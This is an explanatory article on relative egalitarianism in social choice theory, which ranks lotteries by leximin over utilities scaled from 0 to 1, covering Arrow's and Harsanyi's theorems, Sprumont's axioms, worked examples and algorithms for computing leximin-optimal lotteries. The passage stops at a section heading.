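# Relative egalitarianism: ranking social options by leximin over utilities scaled from 0 to 1

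## Background: ranking lotteries for a group when utilities share no common scale

Relative egalitarianism is a rule for combining several people's preferences into a single social ranking. It rescales each person's utility so that, among the outcomes that are feasible and ethically permissible, that person's worst scores 0 and their best scores 1. It then ranks an option higher when its worst-off person has a higher scaled utility, and breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. In *On relative egalitarianism*, Yves Sprumont (2012) gave five axioms that only this rule satisfies.

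Relative egalitarianism is an answer to an old problem in social choice theory, the study of how to derive a group's preferences from those of its members. Finding the worst-off person or adding up total utility requires comparing different people's utilities, but their preferences provide no common scale for doing so. Two results from the 1950s, one by Kenneth Arrow and one by John Harsanyi, framed the problem.

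### Lotteries and utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a probability distribution over definite outcomes. A town that will get a library with probability 0.7 and a swimming pool with probability 0.3 faces a lottery. So does a town that is certain to get the library, with probability 1 on a single outcome. Suppose a resident can compare any two lotteries, ranks them transitively, and does not change her mind abruptly when the probabilities shift by a hair. Suppose also that she never reverses her preference between two lotteries because someone has mixed each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a person has a utility function U, and that she ranks every lottery p, with outcomes x₁, …, xₖ and probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, by its expected value:

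U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ)

We can infer her utilities from her choices. If the library has utility 1 and an empty lot has utility 0, and she finds the pool exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the library and a 0.4 chance of the empty lot, then the pool has utility 0.6. Both the two anchors and their values are arbitrary. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that if the expected value of U represents her preferences, so does the expected value of any function aU + b with a positive, and of no other function. Her preferences therefore determine the relative sizes of her utility gaps (the gap from empty lot to pool is one and a half times the gap from pool to library), but not the zero or unit of her scale.

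This freedom is harmless for one person, but with two people it prevents any simple comparison. Suppose Ann and Ben face a choice between x and y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, rescaled | 0 | 10 |

The last row is Ben's utility times ten, minus twenty. It represents the same preferences, so a coin toss between x and y is still halfway between the two for him. With the first two rows, x has the larger sum, 6 against 4, and the larger minimum, 2 against 1. If the rescaled row replaces Ben's first one, y has the larger sum, 11 against 4, and the larger minimum, 1 against 0, although neither Ann's nor Ben's preferences have changed.

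An egalitarian who wants to find the worst-off person needs more from a common scale than a utilitarian does. Adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount, so the ranking by sum depends only on how people's units compare. The minimum compares levels, so shifting one person's zero can change the ranking. If we add 10 to both of Ann's original numbers, the minimum now favours y, while the sum still favours x.

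### Arrow's independence condition

One response is to do without utility. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare economics, which leaves only each person's ordering of the alternatives. He asked whether some procedure could turn any list of individual orderings into a complete and transitive social ordering. Majority voting cannot, because its results are not always transitive. If one voter ranks three alternatives A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

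Arrow wanted a procedure that responds positively to people's rankings, fixes no social preference in advance, and has no dictator. He also required the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that society's choice from a set of alternatives may depend only on how individuals order the alternatives in that set. He motivated this condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings. He thought the dead candidate's name should be struck out and the rest counted as if the name had never been there.

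Familiar methods fail this test, including the points system that many clubs use. In Arrow's example, two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, x beats z by 10 points to 8. If y, whom all three voters place below x, drops out, a recount among the remaining candidates gives a tie between x and z.

His theorem is that with three or more alternatives no procedure meets all the conditions. In the two-person case, unanimity requires society to prefer one alternative to another whenever both people do. Suppose that society prefers x to y whenever person 1 does and person 2 prefers y to x. Let person 1 rank the alternatives x, y, z and person 2 rank them y, z, x. Society then prefers x to y, and by unanimity y to z, so it prefers x to z although person 2 prefers z to x. By independence, society must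 side with person 1 whenever the two disagree in this way over x and z, and repeating the step for the other pairs makes her a dictator. The same argument applies to person 2, so if neither is a dictator, society must be indifferent whenever the two disagree. But now let them rank the alternatives x, y, z and z, x, y. Society is indifferent between x and z and between y and z, hence also between x and y, which violates unanimity because both people prefer x to y.

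The result also depends on an assumption that Arrow left implicit. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, call it menu independence: society has a single ordering of all conceivable alternatives and applies it to whichever are available. They distinguish it from independence of irrelevant alternatives proper, under which people's preferences over unavailable alternatives do not affect the ranking of the available ones. Relaxing either condition can avoid the result. Sprumont drops menu independence by letting society's ranking of two options change when another option becomes acceptable (menu dependence), but preferences over options outside the acceptable set still cannot affect the ranking.

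Arrow's impossibility remains when people rank lotteries, even though these rankings reveal more about a person than a ranking of outcomes alone. Peitler and Schlag cite a series of proofs of this, dating from 1970 to 1997. Everyone who prefers x to y has the same preferences over lotteries between the two, since they all want x to be as probable as possible. How strongly a person prefers x to y can be measured only relative to a further outcome, and Arrow's assumptions together rule out using further outcomes to compare x and y.

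An example that Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce shows what information Arrow's two restrictions exclude. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. Preferences alone can reflect this difference in stakes only if we consider further alternatives, such as outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead. Compared with those outcomes, moving from y to x is a tiny gain for four children and an enormous loss for the fifth. An aggregation rule that satisfies both restrictions cannot use this information.

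### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

Harsanyi, writing in 1955, used the lotteries and asked that society be rational about them too. Suppose that every individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that society's preferences do as well. Suppose also that society respects unanimity (the Pareto principle): it is indifferent when everyone is, and it prefers one lottery to another when somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Then, in the form Mongin and Pivato give the theorem, society's utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities with positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b:

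W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

In the proof, W depends only on the list of individual utilities because society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists of utilities and their values of W in the same proportion, so W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

The theorem holds for any utility functions that represent the individuals, but the weights depend on which functions one chooses. If Ann and Ben each have weight 1 under the first two rows of the table above, then switching to Ben's rescaled row means his weight must drop to one tenth to keep the social ranking the same. Keeping his weight at 1 gives a different social ranking, with y on top, which also meets Harsanyi's conditions. So "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has chosen the scales. Harsanyi was aware of this. Mongin and Pivato report that he saw each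 observer as bringing their own set of utility functions, and therefore their own weights for the individuals, and they regret that he later abandoned the point.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991, Weymark therefore describes Harsanyi's theorem as an axiomatization of "weighted utilitarian" rules. He also classes it as a single-profile result: it concerns one list of preferences at a time, so it cannot tie the weights for one society to the weights for another with different preferences. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, list this indeterminacy of the weights first among the classical problems with the theorem, citing Weymark's chapter and a 1976 article by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

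Sen and Weymark are better known for another objection. If U is positive, its cube orders all lotteries exactly as U does, although the cube no longer has the expected-value form. They therefore ask why U, rather than its cube, should measure how well a person's life is going. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) summarizes the complaint as being that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion needs cardinal utility, in which the relative sizes of utility gaps carry meaning. The philosopher Hilary Greaves treats the two objections separately in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that the dispute over well-being is largely about what the word means, but she accepts the objection about weights. A 0–1 scale helps only with the weights. It gives equal weights a definite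 meaning because everyone's utility covers the same range, but it doesn't settle whether a tenth of that range is the same amount of well-being for Ann as for Ben.

Harsanyi's theorem poses a further problem for egalitarians that no choice of scale can solve. If society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the Pareto principle, they must take the form of a weighted sum of utilities, which excludes any rule that ranks lotteries first by the utility of the worst-off person. Sprumont therefore drops the requirement that society's ranking take the expected-utility form. His reason goes back to an objection that Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. If two people have opposite preferences over outcomes a and b, a sum with equal weights on the 0–1 scale is the same for a, b and a fair coin toss between them. Diamond thought the toss better than simply choosing b,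 because it gives both people a chance. The relative egalitarian ranking also places the toss higher, because each person has an expected utility of one half under the toss, while somebody has 0 under a or b.

### Where the 0–1 scale came from

To normalize a person's utility, one subtracts her lowest utility over the acceptable outcomes and divides by the difference between her highest and lowest. This cancels the arbitrary zero and unit of her utility scale. If x and y are the only acceptable outcomes, both of Ben's rows in the table become 0 for x and 1 for y.

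Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, found the literature vague about the origin of this scale. Arrow's 1951 book credits the idea to Abraham Kaplan, apparently on the basis of a conversation. Luce and Raiffa discuss it in 1957 without naming a source. Later writers trace it variously to Isbell in 1959, Schick in 1971, Kalai and Smorodinsky in 1975 or Cao in 1981. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that the usual way of constructing a utility function, from gambles between two anchors, already yields numbers between 0 and 1, so one could argue that the idea is as old as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility itself. Using those numbers to compare people is a further step, and Arrow, Luce and Raiffa all discussed the scale as critics. Arrow worried that a new feasible option might change somebody's best or worst outcome and so reorder the existing options. Sprumont later chose to accept this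 menu dependence.

Kalai and Smorodinsky brought the 0–1 scale into bargaining theory in 1975 with a solution for two parties that equalizes their normalized utilities. Imai extended it to any number of parties in 1983. In 1999 Dhillon and Mertens gave axioms for relative utilitarianism, the rule that adds normalized utilities. Sprumont extended the egalitarian idea from picking a bargain to ranking every lottery a society might face, in an article published online in 2012 and in print in 2013. In 2019 he derived the 0–1 scale for cases where people disagree about the probabilities as well as the outcomes. Karni and Weymark returned to relative utilitarianism in 2024, building on Harsanyi's theorem. In a paper from May 2025, revised in May 2026, Kurata and Nakamura gave a simpler set of axioms for the relative egalitarian rule in Sprumont's 2019 setting.

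## The rule and how to compute it

Sprumont starts from a finite set X of acceptable options and looks for a social ranking of every lottery over them. He says little about what belongs in X, except that "lawful" could approximate what he means by ethically acceptable. He thinks nobody can settle the matter without knowing what the options are. If vᵢ is any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for person i, that person's normalized utility from an option x is

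uᵢ(x) = (vᵢ(x) − min vᵢ) / (max vᵢ − min vᵢ)

The minimum and maximum are taken over the options in X. Sprumont derives this choice from an independence axiom. The normalized utility of a lottery is the expected value of uᵢ.

Sprumont defines normalized utility without vᵢ, using the kind of gamble that gave the swimming pool its utility of 0.6. The gamble gives a person her best option with probability p and her worst option otherwise. Her normalized utility from a lottery is the p that makes the gamble as good for her as the lottery. A lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, so no lottery can be better for her than her best option or worse than her worst. Normalized utilities therefore still run from 0 to 1 when lotteries are allowed.

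To compare two lotteries, we list everyone's normalized utilities under each and sort both lists from lowest to highest. Society prefers the lottery with the higher number at the first place where the sorted lists differ. If they never differ, society is indifferent. This rule is called leximin, though some computer scientists call it leximax. Maximin compares only the lowest utility in each list.

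### An example with three people

Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose among options a, b and c.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw utility | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Ben, raw utility | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Cleo, raw utility | −1 | −4 | −11 |
| Ana, normalized | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben, normalized | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cleo, normalized | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Cleo's entry for b, for instance, is (−4 + 11)/(−1 + 11) = 0.7.

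The sorted lists are (0.4, 0.7, 0.8) for b, (0, 1, 1) for a and (0, 0, 1) for c. Option b comes first because its worst-off person has 0.4, while a and c each leave somebody at 0. Maximin ranks a and c equally, but leximin ranks a higher because a's second worst-off person has 1 and c's has 0. The ranking is therefore b, a, c.

A lottery can rank above a, b and c. A fair coin toss between a and c gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so it ranks above b, even though b ranks above both a and c.

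### People who are indifferent between all the options

Suppose a fourth person, Dora, does not care which option society picks. Her best and worst utilities are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. Sprumont assigns her 1 under every lottery. Any other constant would give the same social ranking under leximin.

To see this, we can restate leximin in terms of counts. We compare the two lists at the lowest utility level where they contain different numbers of people, and the list with fewer people at that level ranks higher. Adding Dora to both lists at the same level raises both counts by one, so the ranking doesn't change. The same argument applies to anyone who has equal utility under the two options. Social choice theorists call this property separability.

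Under maximin, an indifferent person's utility can affect the ranking. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives the example of the lists (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5), which tie because both have a minimum of 1. If the first person has 11 instead of 1 in both lists, the minimums become 7 and 3 and the tie disappears, although that person is still indifferent. The number assigned to Dora therefore matters under maximin. If it were 0, every option would tie. If it were 0.5, an option with a minimum of 0.6 would tie with one with a minimum of 0.7. If it is 1, she never affects the minimum, because nobody's normalized utility is higher than that. Sprumont's choice of 1 is thus the only constant that doesn't affect the ranking under either criterion.

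The Pareto principle and his independence axiom would still allow society to rank lists of utilities one way when Dora is indifferent to everything and another way when she is not. His proof also has to rule this out, so he adopts separability as an axiom. To compare a with b, we can replace Dora with someone who regards a and b as equally good and some other option as worse. This newcomer's normalized utility is 1 under both a and b, as Dora's was. Since Dora and the newcomer are each indifferent between a and b, separability requires the social ranking of the two to stay the same.

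### Finding the best lottery

Let p, q and r be the probabilities of a, b and c. The expected normalized utilities are

- Ana: p + 0.8q
- Ben: 0.4q + r
- Cleo: p + 0.7q

We first make the lowest of these three expressions as high as possible. To do this, we maximize a number z, requiring that each expression be at least z, that no probability be negative, and that the probabilities add up to 1. This is a linear program because the quantity to maximize and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

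Next we find who is stuck at the resulting level z. For each person, we maximize that person's utility while keeping everyone else at z or above. Anyone who cannot rise above z is stuck, and we hold them at z from then on. We then maximize the lowest utility among the remaining people, check again who is stuck, and continue until nobody is left. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have independently proposed this method many times.

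Every round must find at least one stuck person. If no one were stuck, then for each remaining person there would be a lottery that lifts that person above z without pushing anyone else below it. An equal mixture of those lotteries would lift all the remaining people above z at once, so z would not have been the maximum. With n people, the procedure therefore ends after at most n rounds.

For Ana, Ben and Cleo the answer is to choose b with probability 10/13 and c with probability 3/13. Ana then has 8/13, and Ben and Cleo have 7/13 each. We can check this by hand. Multiply Ben's utility by 7 and Cleo's by 6, and add:

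7(0.4q + r) + 6(p + 0.7q) = 6p + 7q + 7r = 7 − p

The total is never more than 7. If Ben and Cleo both had more than 7/13, it would be more than 7, so no lottery can raise the minimum above 7/13. A lottery reaches that level only if p = 0 and both of them have exactly 7/13. Cleo's utility is then 0.7q = 7/13, so q = 10/13 and r = 3/13. Ben has 4/13 + 3/13 = 7/13, as required, and Ana has 0.8 × 10/13 = 8/13. Only this lottery attains the maximum, so the later rounds are unnecessary.

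They would matter if there were a fourth option d, identical to b for Ben and Cleo but worth 90 to Ana instead of 80. Her normalized utility from d is 0.9, and nobody's best or worst outcome changes. The highest possible minimum is still 7/13, but many lotteries now reach it, because the 10/13 probability that went to b can be split between b and d in any way. Maximin ranks these lotteries equally, although Ana prefers d and Ben and Cleo are indifferent between the two. The second round holds Ben and Cleo at 7/13 and maximizes Ana's utility, which moves the whole 10/13 to d and gives her a utility of 9/13.

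Two different lotteries can tie for best, but only if every person is indifferent between them. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) prove in *Lexicographic Optimization* that a closed, bounded and convex set of utility lists has exactly one best list by leximin. The lists available through lotteries over finitely many options form such a set. The idea of the proof is that mixing two different tied lists equally gives a better one. For example, if (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) are both available, so is their equal mixture (0.2, 0.7, 0.7), which beats both. Without lotteries, society may have to decide whom to favour. In *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, a study of how to choose a committee that represents several groups, Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason for randomizing.

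They also point out that the guarantee covers only expected utility. A lottery that gives every group an expected utility of 0.5 may pick at random between outcomes that give a group everything or nothing. In the example, the lottery selects c with probability 3/13, and Ana and Cleo then both get their worst option. Someone who cared about the worst-off person after the draw would choose b for certain, which leaves nobody below 0.4. Relative egalitarianism ranks b below the lottery because it compares people's prospects before the draw.

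Listing all the options is impossible when an option is, say, a way of dividing a hundred objects among ten people. Lotteries help here too. Finding the single division that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently, even if each person's utility is just the sum of the values of the objects they receive. With such utilities, maximizing a weighted sum is easy by comparison, because each object can go to the person with the highest weighted value for it. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) show in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* that a leximin-optimal lottery can be constructed by repeatedly calling a procedure that maximizes weighted sums, with different weights each time. This lottery gives positive probability to only a manageable number of options.

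The hand check above shows that the right weights can identify which options to mix in a lottery. With weights 0, 7 and 6 for Ana, Ben and Cleo, options b and c tie for the highest weighted sum, and the best lottery mixes exactly those two. No weighted sum can rank the lottery above both b and c, because the lottery's sum is an average of theirs. Normalization multiplies each person's utility by a positive number and adds a constant, so once we know everyone's best and worst outcomes, an exact solver for weighted sums can handle it by adjusting the weights.

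### Why no numerical score represents the ranking

The procedure needs several rounds because leximin, unlike the sum or the minimum, cannot be represented by a function that gives each list of utilities a single number, with higher numbers for better lists. Endriss states this result, citing a 1988 book by Hervé Moulin, and the two-person case is enough for a short proof.

Suppose there were such a function f. For any level x between 0 and 1, leximin ranks (x, 1) above (x, x), so there is a gap between f(x, x) and the greater number f(x, 1). If y is a higher level than x, leximin ranks (y, y) above (x, 1) because its minimum is higher, so the whole gap for y lies above the gap for x. The gaps therefore never overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each level would have a fraction of its own. But the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on,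 and Cantor proved that the levels between 0 and 1 cannot be. There are too many levels for each to have its own fraction, so f cannot exist.

Tie-breaking prevents leximin from having a numerical score, since maximin, which doesn't break ties, can use the minimum as its score. Tie-breaking also makes leximin discontinuous. The list (x, 1) ranks below (0.5, 0.5) for every x below 0.5, but above it at x = 0.5.

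The ranking is still precise, since anyone can sort two lists and compare them. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026) draws the same distinction for infinite streams of utilities, giving explicit lexicographic rankings that no real-valued function represents.

A score does exist if utilities come in steps of a minimum size. Suppose that three people's utilities are always multiples of 0.1, and that we give the lowest utility a weight of 1, the second lowest 0.09 and the highest 0.0081. A gain of 0.1 for the worst-off person outweighs a loss of 1 for each of the others, which lowers the sum by only 0.0981, and the weighted sum ranks lists exactly as leximin does. Lotteries allow utilities to differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Leximin prefers (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (0.49, 1, 1), but the weighted sum favours the latter,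 because 0.01 for the worst-off person is less than 0.09 × 0.5 for the next. Shrinking the later weights brings the score closer to leximin, as Endriss notes, but for any positive weights, the score will still disagree with leximin on some lists whose lowest utilities differ by a small enough amount.

### What happens when the computation is only approximate

Software that solves linear programs usually rounds numbers, and on harder problems it may stop before it reaches the exact optimum. A small error in the solution lowers a continuous score only slightly, but under leximin an error in an early round changes which options are available in later rounds.

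Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues illustrate this with two people who share one unit of utility. The optimum is 0.5 each. If the solver returns 0.49 for the first round, either person can rise to 0.51 while the other stays at 0.49, so the check identifies nobody as stuck and the procedure may never end.

They recommend an algorithm by Ogryczak and Śliwiński that does not require identifying the people whose utility cannot be raised further. The first round maximizes the lowest utility, the second maximizes the sum of the two lowest, the third maximizes the sum of the three lowest, and so on. Each round preserves the sums already achieved. For Ana, Ben and Cleo the successive sums are 7/13, 14/13 and 22/13, giving the same lottery as before. Each round is also a linear program, because the sum of the two lowest utilities is at least s exactly when every pair of people has a total of at least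 s, and the same holds for larger groups. A few extra variables make it unnecessary to list every pair or larger group.

When the solver errs, the result may be only approximately leximin-optimal. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues call a solution approximately optimal if no alternative does at least as well at all the lower places and better by more than the permitted error at the next. Requiring only that a list come within 10 percent of the optimum at every place would be too weak. Suppose that, on some unnormalized scale, the optimum is (1, 2, 3). That test would accept (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), but if the worst-off person may drop to 0.9, then (0.9, 1000, 1000) might be available, which is far better. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues prove that if each round of the sum-based algorithm comes within a factor α of its optimum, the final result is approximately optimal with factor α²/(1 − α + α²),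 however many people there are. For α = 0.9 this is about 0.89. If each round instead misses by at most a fixed amount, the final error is no larger than that amount.

Sprumont's assumption of finitely many options also helps here, because it makes the set of available utility lists a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Abernethy and colleagues prove that on a polytope the result comes as close as we like to the leximin optimum at every place, provided the solver is accurate enough. This can fail on convex sets with curved boundaries. They construct one whose best list is (0, 0, 1), but where a solver with any positive tolerance, however small, may return a list whose highest entry is only 0.75. Even for polytopes, the accuracy required depends on the shape, so no single tolerance is safe for every problem.

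Another approach is to minimize a smooth function in place of leximin, often the sum of exp(−c·uᵢ) over all n people, where a large c makes low utilities dominate. Abernethy and colleagues show that as c grows, the two lowest utilities quickly approach their leximin levels, falling short by at most roughly (log n)/c. From the third-lowest utility on, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. In their example, the options are the mixtures of (ε, ε, 1) and (0, ⅔, ⅔), where ε is a tiny positive number. Leximin selects (ε, ε, 1), but for any fixed c, a small enough ε keeps the minimizer close to (0, ⅔, ⅔), so the best-off person gets about ⅔ instead of 1.

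This is an error by the standard of leximin, but many people would call it an improvement, since the worst-off person loses almost nothing and someone else gains nearly ⅔. Henzinger and colleagues argue that approximation can be desirable for this reason. Exact leximin ranks an outcome in which every group has 0.01 above one in which a single group has 0 and all the others have 1. The researchers propose versions that ignore differences below a chosen threshold, partly because estimates of utility are noisy and a difference of 0.01 may not be real.

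With normalized utilities and lotteries, a small group can always avoid such a bad outcome. Picking one of n people at random and choosing that person's favourite option gives everyone an expected utility of at least 1/n, so the best lottery also gives the worst-off person at least 1/n. This minimum is 1/3 for three people, and Ben and Cleo's 7/13 is well above it. For a thousand people it is only 0.001, and differences of that size can then decide which lottery is best.

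## How an independence axiom fixes the 0–1 scale

The 0–1 scale comes from an axiom that Sprumont calls Independence of Inessential Expansions, a weak version of Arrow's independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) point out in *Relative Utilitarianism* that any rule that compares the strengths of different people's preferences must violate Arrow's condition.

Sprumont still ignores preferences over options outside the acceptable set, partly because it may be hard to learn what people think of every conceivable option. An example shows why he nevertheless gives up menu independence.

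Suppose that a and b are the only acceptable options, that Ann prefers a, and that Ben prefers b. If neither the people's identities nor the options' names matter, society must be indifferent. Now c also becomes acceptable. Ann ranks the options a, b, c, Ben ranks them c, b, a, and both place b exactly halfway between best and worst. Option b is now a compromise between the extremes a and c, so anyone who values compromise will want society to prefer b to a. Menu independence rules this out because neither person has changed their mind about a and b. On the 0–1 scale, however, b has moved from 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben to 0.5 for each, while a has stayed at 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben.

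Adding c makes a difference here because c is worse for Ann, and better for Ben, than any previously acceptable option. Sprumont's axiom covers new options that fall within everyone's existing range. Let Y consist of the acceptable set X and some new options. Suppose each person ranks the lotteries over X as before, and finds every new option no better than their best option in X and no worse than their worst. Then society must rank the lotteries over X the same way whether the acceptable set is X or Y.

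In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, adding option d was an inessential expansion. Suppose instead that the new option, e, is worth 200 to Ana, twice as much as her previous best, and is as bad for Ben and Cleo as their current worst options. Ana's normalized utility from b falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and her utility from a coin toss between a and c falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The toss used to rank above b but now ranks below it, because the worst-off person has 0.25 under the toss and 0.4 under b. The axiom permits this reversal because e changes Ana's best outcome.

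### Copying options: names cannot matter

Sprumont's first lemma is that the axiom and Pareto indifference together imply neutrality. Pareto indifference is the part of the Pareto principle that makes society indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Neutrality means that if we rename the options and carry everyone's preferences over to the new names, the social ranking carries over too.

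The notation a ≽ b means that society ranks a at least as high as b. Suppose that a ≽ b when the acceptable set is X. Suppose also that each option x in X has a copy x′ outside X, and that everyone is indifferent between x and x′. The set of these copies is X′.

1. Add the copies to X. Nobody's best or worst outcome changes, so a ≽ b still holds in the combined set.
2. Everyone is indifferent between a and a′, and between b and b′. By Pareto indifference society is too, so a′ ≽ b′.
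3. Remove the originals. The combined set is an inessential expansion of X′ as well, so a′ ≽ b′ holds when only the copies are acceptable.

A renaming that swaps a and b would make the copies clash with the originals. In that case, we first copy the options to unused names and then to the final ones. Unused names are always available because Sprumont assumes infinitely many conceivable options and only finitely many acceptable ones.

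Neutrality explains why a and b tied before c was added. Suppose society preferred a when Ann prefers a and Ben prefers b. Neutrality lets us swap the options' names, so society would prefer b when Ann prefers b and Ben prefers a. Anonymity, another of the five axioms, lets us swap the two people's preferences without changing the social ranking. Society would then also prefer b in the original case, a contradiction. The same argument rules out a preference for b.

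### Merging problems: only normalized utilities can matter

A neutral rule could still use a great deal of information about preferences besides normalized utilities. The second lemma excludes nearly all of it. Call an acceptable set together with a list of preferences a problem, and let S be the set of people who are indifferent between all the acceptable options. If a rule satisfies Pareto indifference and Independence of Inessential Expansions, then for each S there is a fixed ordering ≽ₛ of lists of n numbers between 0 and 1, such that in every problem where exactly the people in S are wholly indifferent,

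a ≽ b if and only if (u₁(a), …, uₙ(a)) ≽ₛ (u₁(b), …, uₙ(b))

The converse is also true: any rule of this form satisfies both conditions.

The proof's main idea is to merge problems. Suppose that in one problem, with acceptable set X, option a gives people the list of normalized utilities v and option b gives them w. In another problem, with acceptable set Y, option c gives v and option d gives w. To test whether society could prefer a to b in the first problem but d to c in the second, suppose it does, and that nobody is wholly indifferent in either problem. By neutrality, we can rename the options so that X and Y have none in common. Now form a single problem from all the options in X and Y, in which each person's utility from an option is their normalized utility from it in its original problem.

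Everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 1 within X, and also within Y, so the merged set is an inessential expansion of both. Society must therefore prefer a to b and d to c in the merged problem. But everyone is indifferent between a and c, which both give the list v, and between b and d, which both give w. By Pareto indifference, society is also indifferent within each pair, so it cannot prefer both a to b and d to c.

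The same method rules out cycles. If society ranked v above w in one problem, w above z in another, and z above v in a third, merging the problems would make its ranking circular, but its ranking of any acceptable set must be transitive. When somebody is wholly indifferent, that person has utility 1 under every option, so some lists never occur. Sprumont ranks these missing lists using a 1976 theorem by Suzumura that any suitably cycle-free relation can be extended to a complete ordering.

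Merging X and Y fails if Dora is indifferent among all the options in X but not among those in Y. Adding the options in Y then gives her something better or worse than everything in X, so the expansion is not inessential. The ordering may therefore depend on S unless separability is also assumed.

The lemma also places almost no restriction on the criterion applied to the normalized utilities, which could be the sum, the minimum, leximin or even the dictatorship of one person. Peitler and Schlag combine an independence axiom, which they describe as quite close to Sprumont's, with the requirement that society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and arrive at the sum. In *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, Kurata and Nakamura use the inessential-expansion axiom as a common basis for relative utilitarianism, relative maximin and relative leximin.

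The lemma alone also does not make one person's 0.5 comparable with another's. A rule could square Ann's normalized utilities, leave Ben's unchanged, and then compare the results. Anonymity excludes this, since it requires the lists (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3) to tie. A rule could still cube everyone's normalized utilities before adding them, which would change the ranking by sum. Cubing would not change the leximin ranking, because it never changes which of two numbers is larger.

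### Two rules that the axiom excludes

Without Independence of Inessential Expansions, the other four axioms do not imply the 0–1 scale. Sprumont gives two rules that satisfy those four but apply leximin to numbers other than utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

In his Example 1, a person's utility from a lottery is the share of all acceptable lotteries that the person finds no better than it. Suppose Ann prefers a to c, Ben prefers c to a, and only a and c are acceptable. The lotteries between them form a line from c to a. A fair coin toss is at the midpoint, so it gives both people a utility of 0.5. A lottery that selects a with probability 0.6 gives Ann 0.6 and Ben 0.4, so leximin ranks it below the coin toss.

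Now add an option b that both people find exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.9 chance of a and a 0.1 chance of c. The lotteries over the three options form a triangle. Those that Ann finds no better than the coin toss form a smaller triangle at the corner c, which covers 0.5 of the side towards a and 0.5/0.9 of the side towards b. The smaller triangle has 0.5 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.28, of the total area, so Ann's score for the toss is now 0.28. Ben's preferences are the reverse of hers, so his score is 0.72. The lottery with a 0.6 chance of a now gives Ann 0.4 and Ben 0.6, and therefore ranks above the toss. Each person's best and worst outcomes are unchanged, and Ann's score for the toss fell only because she prefers many of the new lotteries to it.

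These scores represent each person's preferences correctly, but a mixture of two lotteries need not have a score midway between theirs. Sprumont notes that Dhillon and Mertens don't face this difficulty. They require society's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, and a ranking by the sum of such scores generally violates it.

Example 2 makes each person's scale depend on other people's preferences. It divides preferences into two classes. These could be coarse preferences, which place the definite outcomes on at most two levels, and fine preferences, which use more. Each person's normalized utility is squared once for every other person with fine preferences, so the exponent is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Society then applies leximin to the results.

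Suppose Ann finds a and b equally good and c worse, while Ben's normalized utilities from a, b and c are 0, 0.5 and 1. Ann's preferences are coarse and Ben's are fine, so the rule squares her utilities but not his. Consider two lotteries:

| | Probabilities of a, b, c | Normalized utilities (Ann, Ben) | Scores in Example 2 (Ann, Ben) | Scores after adding d (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.36, 0.5 | 0.36, 0.25 |
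| y | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.49, 0.4 | 0.49, 0.16 |

Relative egalitarianism ranks x above y, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The rule in Example 2 ranks y above x, because 0.4 is more than 0.36. The last column adds an option d that both people find as good as a coin toss between a and c. Ann now has three levels, so her preferences count as fine and the rule squares Ben's utilities too. This reverses its ranking of x and y, although d is no better than anyone's best option and no worse than anyone's worst.

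Example 2 satisfies separability, under which people who are indifferent between two options cannot affect how society ranks them. When such a person's preferences change from coarse to fine, the rule squares everybody else's scores once more. Squaring all these scores preserves their order, so leximin gives the same ranking.

### Would a weaker axiom be enough?

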